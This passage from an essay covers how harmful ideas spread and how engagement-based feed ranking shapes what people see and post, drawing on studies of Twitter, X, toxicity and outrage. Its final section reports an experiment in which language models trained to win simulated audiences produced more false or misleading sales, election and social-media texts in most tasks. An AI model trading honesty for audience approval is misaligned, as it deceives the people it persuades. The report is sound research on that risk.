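Kulveit takes the cattle-killing as evidence that an idea can't survive if it harms people too much. Nobody today seems to believe the prophecy, and in his account the belief died out with the community it destroyed.

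But the community survived. A reader of Kulveit's essay pointed out that there are now more than nine million Xhosa. Many thousands of believers lived through the famine but lost their faith in the prophecy. The dead did not rise in February 1857, when Nongqawuse had said they would. At first her followers blamed the people who had refused to kill their cattle, much as believers in witchcraft blamed continuing hail on witches who were still at large. The killing reached its height in the last days before a new date, and when that date passed too, they turned against her. In the terms of the formula, the prophecy ended mostly through abandonment rather than the loss of hosts.

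The expectation of rescue from heaven, which had helped make the instruction to kill cattle believable, outlasted the instruction. Bradford and Qotole quote a writer who announced in 1888 that the Broad-Chested One was coming to deliver the Xhosa from their government. Nongqawuse's visitors had invoked the same name.

The case therefore suggests that an idea is unlikely to last if it quickly ruins its hosts and promises something by a set date. This limit came too late to help the people who starved, because the belief had reached most of the nation before the famine. Learned resistance helped a little. Some of those who refused to kill their cattle had already come to distrust seers, but they were a small minority.

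Famous disasters are also a poor sample of harmful beliefs. Historians remember the cattle-killing because it was so extreme, but a belief that led people to lose a tenth of their cattle every year might have lasted much longer without attracting notice.

### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the limits on harmful culture used to work reasonably well and have now largely failed. In *Our Big Oops* he compares a culture to a car that stays on the road only while its speed, the bends ahead and the driver's reactions stay within certain bounds. Culture likewise needs enough variety and selection to keep up with changes in its surroundings and with its own tendency to drift.

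Hanson argues that conditions three hundred years ago helped limit harmful customs. The world's population doubled about once in a thousand years, so customs rarely went out of date. There were hundreds of thousands of largely separate peasant cultures, and war, famine and disease often tested them. When one drifted into bad habits, its neighbours soon replaced it.

All of this has changed. The world economy now doubles in less than twenty years. Nations absorbed peasant cultures, and a worldwide elite culture has since replaced much of what made nations different. Cultures hardly ever die now, because of peace and prosperity. People also admire activists who change norms for reasons that have little to do with survival, so norms change faster.

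Hanson worries about norms that individuals can hardly change on their own, such as when to marry, how long to study and what to admire. Some of these may drift at random. Others may slide back towards the habits of foragers, with more leisure, travel and democracy and less work, religion and war, as the pressures that made people into farmers ease. In technology and business, by contrast, a firm can try a new production method on its own, and if the method fails, the firm drops it or goes bankrupt. Hanson credits this for the record rates of innovation he sees in those areas today, though he expects innovation to halt if the world's population and economy decline.

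His main evidence is falling fertility. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put the world average at about 2.25 births per woman in 2024, down from 3.3 in 1990. More than half of countries were below 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population steady without migration. South Korea's rate fell to 0.72 in 2023 and rose to 0.75 in 2024. The UN expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s at a little over ten billion.

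Demographers usually begin their explanations of falling birth rates with child mortality, since parents who expect all their children to live don't need to have as many. They also point to contraception, longer schooling, paid work for women, and the cost of housing and education. People marry later, and when women have children later, the annual birth rate drops for a time even if they end up with just as many. Some demographers, including Ron Lesthaeghe and Dirk van de Kaa, give more weight to changing values, and historical research on Europe found that small families often spread within a language area even where economic conditions differed. This gives Hanson some support, since it suggests people partly learn from one another how many children to want. But much of the decline looks like a sensible response to new circumstances, which is hard to describe as drift.

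A low-fertility culture can keep growing if it converts enough outsiders. Without converts, a culture whose members average 1.4 children, when 2.1 would keep their numbers steady, shrinks by a third each generation. It still grows if it gains more than one convert for every two children raised in it. Cities, universities and television have at times recruited other people's children on about this scale, but they can't do so indefinitely if birth rates fall everywhere else too.

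Hanson expects the eventual winners to be small, inward-looking religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, or ultra-Orthodox Jews, whose numbers he says double every twenty years. At that rate, a group would grow about 33,000-fold in three centuries. He compares this to the rise of Christianity in the Roman Empire. The projection assumes that such groups will maintain their birth rates and retain their children as members throughout that period, while living next to a culture that is very good at recruiting.

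### Objections to Hanson

Fertility may be the wrong thing to measure. A couple who wanted one child and had one has no reason to complain, even though a small family is a failure by the standard of genetic fitness. Hanson answers that lineages with low fertility disappear, and that anybody who hopes to achieve something through their descendants needs to have some. That is true, but teachers, writers and inventors also affect the future through people who are not their descendants, and some people don't mind what happens to their lineage.

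It is also unclear by whose standards drift is a problem. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a response to a talk he gave in 2024, observes that selection is working as it should when a more adaptive culture replaces a less adaptive one, even if that means the Amish replace liberal societies. Hanson says he is looking at culture from the outside, but the losses he describes, such as slower innovation and less freedom, are losses by the standards of his own culture. The response suggests that he could simply say that illiberal groups are growing faster and that this is bad. That seems right about his values, though his theory also gives a reason to expect a culture's norms to go wrong before a rival replaces it.

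Cultures still compete without anyone having to die, because people move between countries, change religion and leave one way of life for another. A reader of Hanson's essay thought a religious revival might produce a more adaptive culture without the centuries a small group would need to multiply. Hanson would probably reply that people choose among cultures by status, and that the markers of status are drifting as well. If so, whether this competition limits harmful ideas depends on how well people judge what is good for them, and Hanson offers little direct evidence about that.

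The old selection was also brutal, since famine selected against cultures by starving their people. Hanson concedes that bringing back war, poverty and disease would do severe harm and might not even work. Those pressures also did not select for welfare as such. They favoured peasant cultures that could feed soldiers and replace the dead, and a culture could do both while making most of its members miserable.

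Hardship can even help harmful ideas spread. The Xhosa of the 1850s had suffered war, disease and hunger, and Peires thinks that a belief like Nongqawuse's "would have starved on the scepticism" of people with wealth and opportunities. The witch-hunts around Trier followed years of ruined harvests. Peace and prosperity may have weakened selection between cultures, as Hanson says, but they have also given people more time to check a promise before they risk everything on it, and more to lose if it is false.

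## What engagement-based ranking favours

People scrolling through a feed decide in a second or two whether to stop at a post, whereas those who heard Nongqawuse's prophecy had months to decide whether to believe it. The ranking system learns from these quick decisions, so whether it favours what people value depends on how well the decisions reflect their values.

### What behaviour reveals

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which are what people say they want, from revealed preferences, which are what their behaviour suggests they want. They have usually trusted behaviour more, because people give survey answers that sound respectable and then do something else. Someone who asks for documentaries but watches cake videos every evening may prefer cake videos. Gamba and colleagues also note that platforms collect far more data on behaviour than they could collect in ratings, and that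 this data avoids the problem of people using rating scales differently.

But people often do things they would rather not do. A dieter who eats a slice of cake has revealed a preference for cake, but might not want a colleague to leave another slice on the desk every morning. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, cite research showing that people also keep to habits even when better alternatives exist. The same action can also have different motives. Trattner (2026), in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, points out that people may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true. Similarly, a reply can express approval or contempt, and a system that counts replies treats both as interest.

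Lerman thinks prediction makes this worse. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A system that learns to predict behaviour will therefore mostly learn to predict these reactions.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with recommendations based on what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. These mixed results make it hard to judge what serves people by any single measure, including enjoyment.

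Ranking by a better-chosen behaviour might narrow the gap, as YouTube's move from clicks to watch time may have done. But Gamba and colleagues describe a continuing dispute over whether watch time is a good sign of satisfaction or promotes videos that hold people's attention but that they don't value afterwards.

### An audit of Twitter

Researchers can test whether a ranking system promotes what users value by asking users about the posts it chose. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) did this in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. They published their hypotheses in advance, then studied 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. Over the same period, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person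 followed. Participants saw all the tweets in random order, rated the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. For political tweets, they also rated how partisan and how hostile the tweet was, and how it made them feel about each side.

The newest-first timeline was the baseline. The table gives the difference between the two timelines in standard deviations, so zero means no difference.

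| Participants' judgement | Effect of Twitter's ranking |
|---|---|
| Author is angry, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author is angry, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Tweet is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
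| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 would make a random tweet from Twitter's ranking angrier than a random one from the newest-first timeline about 63 per cent of the time. With an effect of 0.06, readers would prefer the ranked tweet only about 52 per cent of the time.

Readers felt more of every emotion in the survey, including sadness and anxiety, under engagement-based ranking. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their algorithms keep people coming back.

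Earlier studies had found that emotional tweets get more engagement, but that could have been because people chose to follow emotional accounts. Comparing ranked tweets with a newest-first baseline removes much of that explanation. People might still like the angriest tweets from the accounts they follow and have no way to ask for them. But when asked whether they wanted to see similar tweets, people wanted the ranked political tweets less than the newest-first ones, even though Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site.

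The case against the ranking is weaker outside politics. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred its choices, so the audit doesn't show that engagement ranking generally gives people what they don't want. The audit also covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. People asked for an opinion on some twenty tweets in a row may judge them differently from people who can scroll past. On the other hand, the algorithm had some influence on the baseline too, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

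### Values on X

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates which values made a post from an account the user followed more likely to reach X's "For You" feed. In September and October 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users of X how important each of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 19 basic values was to them. These values include caring, tradition, societal security and the preservation of nature. A browser extension collected each person's "For You" feed and the posts available from accounts they followed, and a language model labelled the values each post expressed.

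Posts about following rules, security and tradition did well, while posts about caring, being dependable, concern for everybody and protecting nature did badly. A feed like this will poorly match the values of anyone who ranks caring near the top.

Epstein and colleagues ordered the 19 values by their importance to the person and by how strongly the ranking promoted them, then compared the two orders. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The posts available from followed accounts matched people's values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.302, but the values the ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.150 with people's own. Users of both parties believed the ranking's correlation with their values was slightly positive.

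The same measure, applied to what people did over the next 24 hours, suggests a reason for the mismatch:

| Match with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking promoted | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts they liked | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to hardly matched those values. Twitter's 2023 ranking weighted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If Democrats reply to posts that offend them, the system may learn to show them more such posts, which attract more replies. Epstein and colleagues suggest this is the likely mechanism but say it still needs a causal test.

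The evidence that replies cause the mismatch is thin. The study used labelled data on 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, which suggests about 65 replies in all. X has since cut the weight of a reply by more than half. If replies are the cause and the other weights haven't fallen proportionally, the mismatch should have shrunk. Repeating the study would show whether it has.

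The main result is better supported than the explanation for it. A second study, also planned in advance, found a correlation of −0.199 for Democrats but a slightly positive one of 0.037 for Republicans. So the ranking may be out of line with Democrats' values and roughly neutral towards Republicans'. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says the work shows that people engage more with content they disagree with. The table doesn't support that for likes or reposts, and supports it only weakly for Democrats' replies.

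People don't necessarily want to see posts that express their values. Someone who cares deeply about nature might use X for football. This may be part of why Milli and colleagues, who asked about the tweets directly, found a slight overall preference for the ranked ones, while Epstein and colleagues found a mismatch.

### Ranking by what people say they want

If behaviour is a poor guide, a platform could rank posts by stated preference. Milli and colleagues tested this on the tweets they already had, giving each one 1 point if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then keeping the ten highest of roughly twenty. The tweets in the resulting timeline expressed more happiness and less anger than those in Twitter's, were less partisan, and contained less hostility between political sides.

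Most of the improvement came from showing participants fewer tweets from their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own party. Attacks on the opposing party stayed about as common as before. People had asked for less hostility towards themselves, which may make the feed more pleasant to read without making anyone less hostile to others.

Milli and colleagues found a partial remedy. Many tweets had equal scores, and breaking these ties in favour of tweets without hostility, instead of at random, sharply reduced attacks without showing participants more of their own side. The pool of tweets was also very small, and Twitter's engagement ranking had chosen about half of it. People might welcome civil posts from opponents if they were shown some. Earlier Facebook research that defined groups by race or religion even found that ranking by stated preference reduced the share of posts from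 people's own group. People may endorse favouring their own party on reflection, whereas they more often favour their own race without thinking.

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied how 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 explained the gap between the news they said they wanted and the news they engaged with. In a survey with a mock feed, the participants said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from sources that the rating company NewsGuard considers unreliable. They mostly blamed the algorithm, which they thought put engagement ahead of quality. Each participant then put together a news feed for an invented person. They rated these feeds as more satisfying than a feed built for engagement, and the sources were more reliable. When choosing what to include, they balanced accuracy and diversity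 against what the invented person would find relevant or entertaining.

Kim and colleagues can't show how common the gap is, because they deliberately excluded the four otherwise eligible people who didn't have one. The researchers asked participants to choose for somebody else so that they would worry less about looking good. This may also have made virtuous choices easier, since participants didn't have to live with the results.

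Large platforms already use some of their users' stated preferences. Milli and colleagues report that 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed at a workshop that many platforms ask users about individual posts, predict their answers for other posts and include the predictions in the ranking. This can even make people more likely to stay with a platform. But far fewer people answer surveys than scroll, so the predictions are harder to make, and engagement still dominates. Asking about broad values requires fewer answers. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to label posts with Schwartz's values, then reorders each user's feed to fit that user's priorities. Epstein warns that a similar tool might do little more than echo people's tastes.

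### Hiding toxic posts

A platform that wanted to please its users might begin by removing the nastiest posts. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested how this would affect engagement. They recruited 742 people to install a browser extension for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, the extension hid toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of participants. It treated a post or comment as toxic if a classifier predicted that more than three in ten human raters would find it rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. It hid about 7 per cent of what this group would have seen, without telling them when the hiding started.

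The users' engagement, measured by an index of time, clicks, posts and other activity, fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9 per cent, and the number of advertisements people saw there fell by 27 per cent. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on related sites, such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. The toxicity of their own posts and comments also fell, by 30 per cent on Facebook and 25 per cent on Twitter. A platform that hid toxic content would therefore lose some advertising to its competitors, while part of the benefit would go to people who read its users' posts.

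Less engagement doesn't mean that people were worse off. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues describe a user who dislikes toxic posts but can't resist reading the comments underneath, and perhaps joining in. More toxic posts would raise this person's engagement and lower their welfare. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments, an increase of 18 per cent, though they earned nothing for doing so. The researchers also asked how much money people would need to read similar posts again. They found suggestive evidence that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one. People wanted no extra money for a post that was merely profane, and they found it more entertaining than a polite version. So curiosity sometimes led people to posts they disliked, as well as to posts they enjoyed.

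A later experiment complicates the case for ranking hateful posts by what people say about them instead of whether they click on them. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks and measured the effects on 664 people with standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression. Symptoms worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Symptoms were still higher six weeks after the experiment ended.

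Hiding an equal share of posts at random had no such effect, so the cause was not just seeing fewer posts. Loneliness changed most, rising by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from celebrities and organisations. There was almost none among people who mainly used Reddit, where communities form around topics. Most toxic political posts with a recognisable affiliation came from the user's own side. The researchers think that people lost track of what their friends and allies were arguing about. Such arguments may be unpleasant to read, but someone who never sees them may not know why two friends have fallen out.

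This was one experiment on people who use social media on desktop computers, and the result surprised the researchers. It doesn't show that toxic posts are good for their targets or for society, and the researchers cite evidence that online hatred leads to violence. But if the result holds up, people can be wrong about what is good for them when they answer a survey as well as when they click.

### Where ranking helps

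Nobody wants an unsorted feed of hundreds of millions of posts, so personalised ranking is best compared with other ways of choosing what to show. In a large field experiment that Uğurel and Yabe cite, Donnelly and colleagues compared personalised product rankings with a bestseller list that was the same for everybody. Personalised rankings left shoppers substantially better off, though some gained much more than others.

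That result is strong evidence against treating all personalisation as a trick, but shopping differs from scrolling through a feed. A bestseller list is bad for anyone with unusual taste, whereas a newest-first feed from accounts people chose is already personal. A purchase also costs money, so people probably think about it for longer than they do about a click. Uğurel and Yabe suggest a further test for recommendations of places to go, where a bad choice wastes travel time. Under their test, the system should make a suggestion only if following it is likely to leave the person better off, or at least not much worse off than the best alternative would. Otherwise it should suggest something safer or make no suggestion.

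Likes and reposts matched people's values in the study of X, so a ranking could give more weight to them and less to replies without surveying users. Milli and colleagues also cite an experiment in which moving hostile political posts down the feed on X did not reduce how often people liked and shared posts. Together with the toxicity experiment, this suggests that how much engagement a platform loses depends a good deal on which posts it demotes and whether it hides them completely.

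Many people also say they like algorithmic feeds. In a 2026 poll, YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46 per cent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent preferred algorithmic ones. Among the heaviest users, 38 per cent preferred chronological feeds and 44 per cent preferred algorithmic ones. Heavy users know the product best, and their feeds have had the most data to learn from, so their opinion deserves weight. But people who like algorithmic feeds will spend more time on them, and people who dislike them may have left. Long use may also have changed what people like. The poll can't separate these explanations, and even among the heaviest users, fewer than half preferred algorithmic feeds.

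### A product people wish did not exist

The evidence so far concerns individual posts or ways of ordering them, but people might like most of what they see and still wish the whole platform would go away. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) used real money to measure that wish among American college students.

In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) first asked students how much four weeks of access to TikTok was worth to them if everyone else kept using it. The average was $55. Economists usually measure a product's benefit to its users this way, and by this measure TikTok benefits them a lot. The researchers then asked about switching TikTok off for everyone on campus, including the student. The same users would pay an average of $24 for that. Including non-users raised the average to $43. The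 results for Instagram were similar.

The two answers are consistent. If we set the value of a campus without TikTok at zero, the averages for users imply the following:

| Situation over four weeks | Value to the average user |
|---|---|
| Nobody on campus uses TikTok | $0 |
| Everyone uses it, including the student | −$24 |
| Everyone else uses it and the student doesn't | −$79 |

Each student does better by joining, because −$24 is better than −$79, but when they all join, they all end up worse off than if nobody had. This can happen even when students have self-control and judge correctly what they want, because staying away becomes unpleasant once everyone else is there.

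Users who would prefer a platform not to exist most often said they used it anyway because they feared missing out. About three quarters of such Instagram users and 40 per cent of such TikTok users gave this reason. Others mentioned entertainment, information or addiction. When asked the same question about maps apps, people usually cited convenience.

College students may feel this pressure more than other people, and a campus without TikTok still has other things to scroll through. Students who had lived without TikTok for a year might also value it differently. But the finding exposes a weakness in every test that asks people about one post at a time. A student could want every video in the feed, given that their friends are watching, and still vote to abolish the feed. Bursztyn and colleagues emphasise that companies also have an incentive to make it worse to be without the product, for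 example by restricting what people without an account can see, because this raises demand. No change in ranking would fix that, and one student who deletes the app only moves from the second row of the table to the third. The researchers suggest regulating such features, taxing social media or helping people leave together.

### Telling the feed what to show

Platforms have begun to offer people who stay more direct ways to state their preferences. In October 2026, Meta announced that Facebook users could describe their interests and complain about recommendations in their own words. A language model interprets what they write, and recommendations can change within the same session. Threads lets people address its algorithm in a public post. Instagram has topic controls for several feeds, and TikTok lets people adjust topics and filter out keywords.

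Trattner asks what happens when a user's instruction conflicts with what they do next. Meta combines written requests with its existing signals, so a request is one piece of evidence among many. TikTok says its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely. Instagram lets people reset their recommendations, but then personalises them again based on later behaviour.

A single lapse can outweigh a user's request to see less of something. With the older reply weight, the photograph of a layer cake scored 0.127 and the post claiming that butter ruins a sponge scored 0.223. Suppose the user asks for fewer quarrels, and the system halves the score of every quarrel. The post about butter falls to 0.111, below the photograph. A week later the user gives in and replies to a quarrel, and the system raises its estimate of the chance that they will reply to the post about butter from 1.5 to 2 per cent.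 The post's score, after halving, is now 0.145, which puts it back above the photograph even though the system is still applying the user's request. These numbers are invented, and platforms don't publish how much weight they give such requests.

Letting people's behaviour override their settings isn't always wrong. People forget what they chose, and someone who asked for no football during a bad season may be glad to have it back. As with Bob and his conspiracy theories, the choice is between earlier and later values, though this case is milder. Trattner suggests letting people say which kind of request they are making. A month's pause should last a month unless they deliberately cancel it, even if they read one article on the subject. A softer request to "show less" could go on adapting. Platforms should also explain what will replace the content they remove, and a reader who wants fewer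 disaster videos shouldn't lose the local newspaper they chose to follow.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling. The law gives adults no general right to a full reset of their recommendations. Voluntary guidelines from 2025 recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects, but only for children.

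Even a control that works as promised helps only if people use it well. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which users had controls but struggled to get the recommendations they wanted. Many other people never open the settings, so they still guide their recommendations only through their behaviour.

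## How ranking changes what people produce

Even a reader who sets a feed's controls perfectly can choose only among posts that somebody has made, and ranking influences what people make. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026), a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, treats engagement ranking as a selection environment. Ranking rewards some messages, the people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply gradually changes for everyone, including readers whose own opinions never changed. This can happen much faster than biological selection because people deliberately imitate what succeeded last time, while mutations are random.

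### Why an experiment on one feed misses this

Researchers often test a feed by changing the ranking for some users and comparing them with users who kept the old one. Clementson points out that such experiments have had mixed results for political opinions. But regardless of the results, both groups choose from the same supply of posts.

Suppose that 10 in every 100 baking posts were quarrels before a platform began to rank by engagement. Quarrels ranked high, so people wrote more of them, and now they make up 20 in every 100. The ranked feed shows 30, and a newest-first feed shows 20. An experiment comparing the two feeds would measure a difference of 10, but readers of the ranked feed would see 20 fewer quarrels if the platform had never ranked by engagement. The other 10 are the extra quarrels people wrote because of the ranking, which appear in both feeds. The Twitter audit by Milli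 and colleagues has the same limitation, because its newest-first tweets came from people who had been posting under the ranking for years.

Moving one reader to a different feed also does not noticeably change what a creator earns from a quarrel. To detect a change in what people produce, researchers would have to change the ranking for a whole community and then follow the people who post there. This is expensive and leaves them with only a few communities to compare.

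### Whose reactions count

Ranking by likes and shares gives the most influence to the people who like and share the most, who aren't typical readers. In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2025) asked 432 Americans to pick one of ten articles about the same news event and say whether they would like or share it. People on the far left said they would like or share the article about 50 per cent of the time and people on the far right about 47 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for everyone else.

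In a second experiment, 1,534 people chose articles from lists ranked by earlier participants' choices. One version gave an article a point for each click and showed everyone the same list. The other also gave 100 points for each like or share, and kept separate lists for the left, centre and right. In that version, people on the left and right clicked about 20 per cent more often on extreme articles from their own side, and 15 to 20 per cent less often on centrist ones. Centrist articles fell from an average position of 2.4 in the shared list to 5.5 in the list for the right, while far-right articles rose from 7.7 to 3.2.

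This experiment shows the rewards that publishers would face, not how they would respond, because nobody in it wrote anything. An outlet with an extreme slant would gain readers without changing what it published. The experiment also changed two things at once, the separate lists and the reward for likes and shares, and in simulations the lists had the larger effect. D'Ignazi and colleagues ran each version only three times per topic and measured what people clicked on, not what they came to believe.

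Early rewards, such as likes, also attract later ones, such as clicks. In *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026), D'Ignazi, Starnini and colleagues showed 204 people articles with randomly assigned numbers of likes and shares. The articles with the most likes got 21 per cent of the clicks, and those with the fewest got 7.2 per cent. Creators can therefore easily misread their own success. If a video of a tall cake does well because a few early viewers happened to like it, the baker may conclude that people want tall cakes.

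### Learning to express outrage

In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues used 12.7 million tweets from 7,331 people to study how people respond to likes and shares on their own posts. About half of these people had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's contested nomination to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about United Airlines forcibly removing a passenger from a plane. Software trained on 26,000 labelled tweets identified moral outrage, meaning anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish.

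When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2 to 3 per cent more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The estimate controls for how much the user tweeted and how well their other tweets did. The effect is small, but it was weaker in people who had been tweeting for longer, so many of them may have done most of their learning before the study. Outrage rose when the response was better than the previous week's average. When the response was worse, outrage fell in the Kavanaugh group but not reliably in the other group. If people learn less from disappointment than from success, outrage may rise more easily than it falls.

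People with more extreme contacts expressed more outrage, regardless of their own politics. Likes affected them less, perhaps because they could tell what their circle expected by reading its posts.

Records like these can't show that the likes caused the outrage, so Brady and colleagues ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from an imaginary network, then chose an outraged or a neutral tweet to post in each of 30 rounds. When outrage earned more likes, people who had seen a calm feed learned to choose outrage, and their odds of doing so rose by about 10 per cent a round. Those who had seen an angry feed mostly chose outrage from the start. In the second experiment, neutral tweets earned more likes for half of the participants, who learned to post neutral tweets. Because participants were told to collect likes and chose between ready-made tweets,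 the experiments show that people can learn this way but not how often they do.

Evidence from other platforms is mixed. *Testing Hypotheses from the Social Approval Theory of Online Hate* (2025) analysed 110 million messages from Parler, a social network popular with the American right. Users whose hateful posts got more upvotes were less likely than other users to make their next post toxic. Over longer periods, upvotes and toxicity were unrelated for posts but rose together for comments, at least from week to week and month to month. Hateful posts may have been so common on Parler that users learned nothing from a few more upvotes. This explanation is only a guess, but it would fit what Brady and colleagues found in extreme networks.

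*Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2024) used 11 million Reddit posts to compare users who had received positive feedback with similar users who hadn't. The first group later posted slightly more often, their posts scored 57 per cent higher, and moderators removed slightly fewer of them. A high score partly reflects popularity, but the fewer removals suggest that encouragement can also teach people to follow a community's rules.

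Likes can teach people outrage only if outrage tends to earn more of them. An earlier study by Brady and others found that people shared tweets more when they contained more moral and emotional words. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, showed that a model based on these words predicted sharing no better than a deliberately absurd one based on the letters X, Y and Z. Brady, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, then combined 27 studies covering 4.8 million messages. Each additional moral-emotional word was associated with 12 per cent more sharing, compared with 20 per cent in the original study. The association now looks solid, but it is harder to say whether the words themselves cause the sharing, which was much of Burton and colleagues' complaint.

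### Clickbait and quality

A creator can use a cheap trick and still do good work. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model what happens when all creators choose whatever mix of the two pays best. In its simplest form, the model works like this:

1. Each creator makes one post and chooses its quality, q, and its amount of clickbait, g. Clickbait here means any trick that raises engagement but makes the post worse for readers. The post costs q + γg to make, where γ is less than 1, so clickbait is cheaper than quality.
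2. A reader gets a benefit of α + q − g/t from the post. α is the value of a post that nobody put any effort into, and t is the reader's tolerance for clickbait. Readers ignore posts with a negative benefit.
3. The platform shows the post with the highest engagement, q + g, among those the reader would accept.
4. The creator of that post earns 1. The others earn nothing, but they have still paid their costs.

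Immorlica and colleagues look for an equilibrium, where no creator can do better by changing only their own strategy. Raising engagement takes less effort with clickbait than with quality, so creators add clickbait until readers are about to leave. After that, they can add more only if they also improve the post enough to keep readers, which means that q = g/t − α. Quality and clickbait therefore rise together, so a baker with a better recipe can use a more exaggerated thumbnail without losing readers.

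The table works out the equilibrium for two creators and identical readers, with α and t both equal to 1.

| How the platform chooses a post | Average quality of the post shown | Average benefit to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| By engagement, clickbait is free | 0.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, clickbait costs half as much as quality | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| At random | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 1.67 |

When clickbait takes no effort, readers see good posts, but the clickbait cancels out their benefit. If the platform chooses posts at random, creators have no reason to make an effort, and readers get mediocre posts without clickbait, which leave them better off. Ranking by quality is best, but platforms can't observe quality directly.

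The first two rows also show that average quality falls when clickbait takes more effort, because creators put effort into clickbait that they could have put into quality. Immorlica and colleagues therefore suggest that platforms might improve what people see by publishing their ranking rules, as X has done, because creators would waste less effort working out how to game them. But in this example, readers get no benefit when clickbait takes no effort, even though average quality is higher.

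Random choice beats engagement ranking here only because an effortless post is better than nothing (α is above zero). If α is zero or less, identical readers gain nothing from either method. The comparison also assumes a handful of posts that might all suit the reader, whereas a random choice from everything on YouTube would be useless. When readers differ in their tolerance for clickbait, engagement ranking sometimes does better than random choice. If their tolerances differ widely, engagement ranking can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because each creator aims at a small group and has little reason to invest in quality.

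Immorlica and colleagues tested the link between quality and clickbait on Twitter survey data from 1,730 people, using the tweet author's anger as a measure of clickbait and the number of likes as a measure of quality. Angrier tweets had more likes, but the correlation was weak, at 0.131 in the ranked feed and 0.086 in the newest-first feed. This is poor evidence for the model, because people may like angry tweets regardless of their quality.

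### Language models trained to win an audience

A language model can learn what wins faster than people can, because it can learn from thousands of contests in a single training run. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election campaign statements and social media posts about real products, candidates and news stories. For each one, a model wrote two versions. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people, each of whom commented on the versions and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the version most of them picked and, in the method shown here, also trained it to predict their comments.

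They ran the trained models against their untrained versions on new material, and used GPT-4o to check the texts for false or misleading claims.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Texts flagged before | Texts flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
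| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

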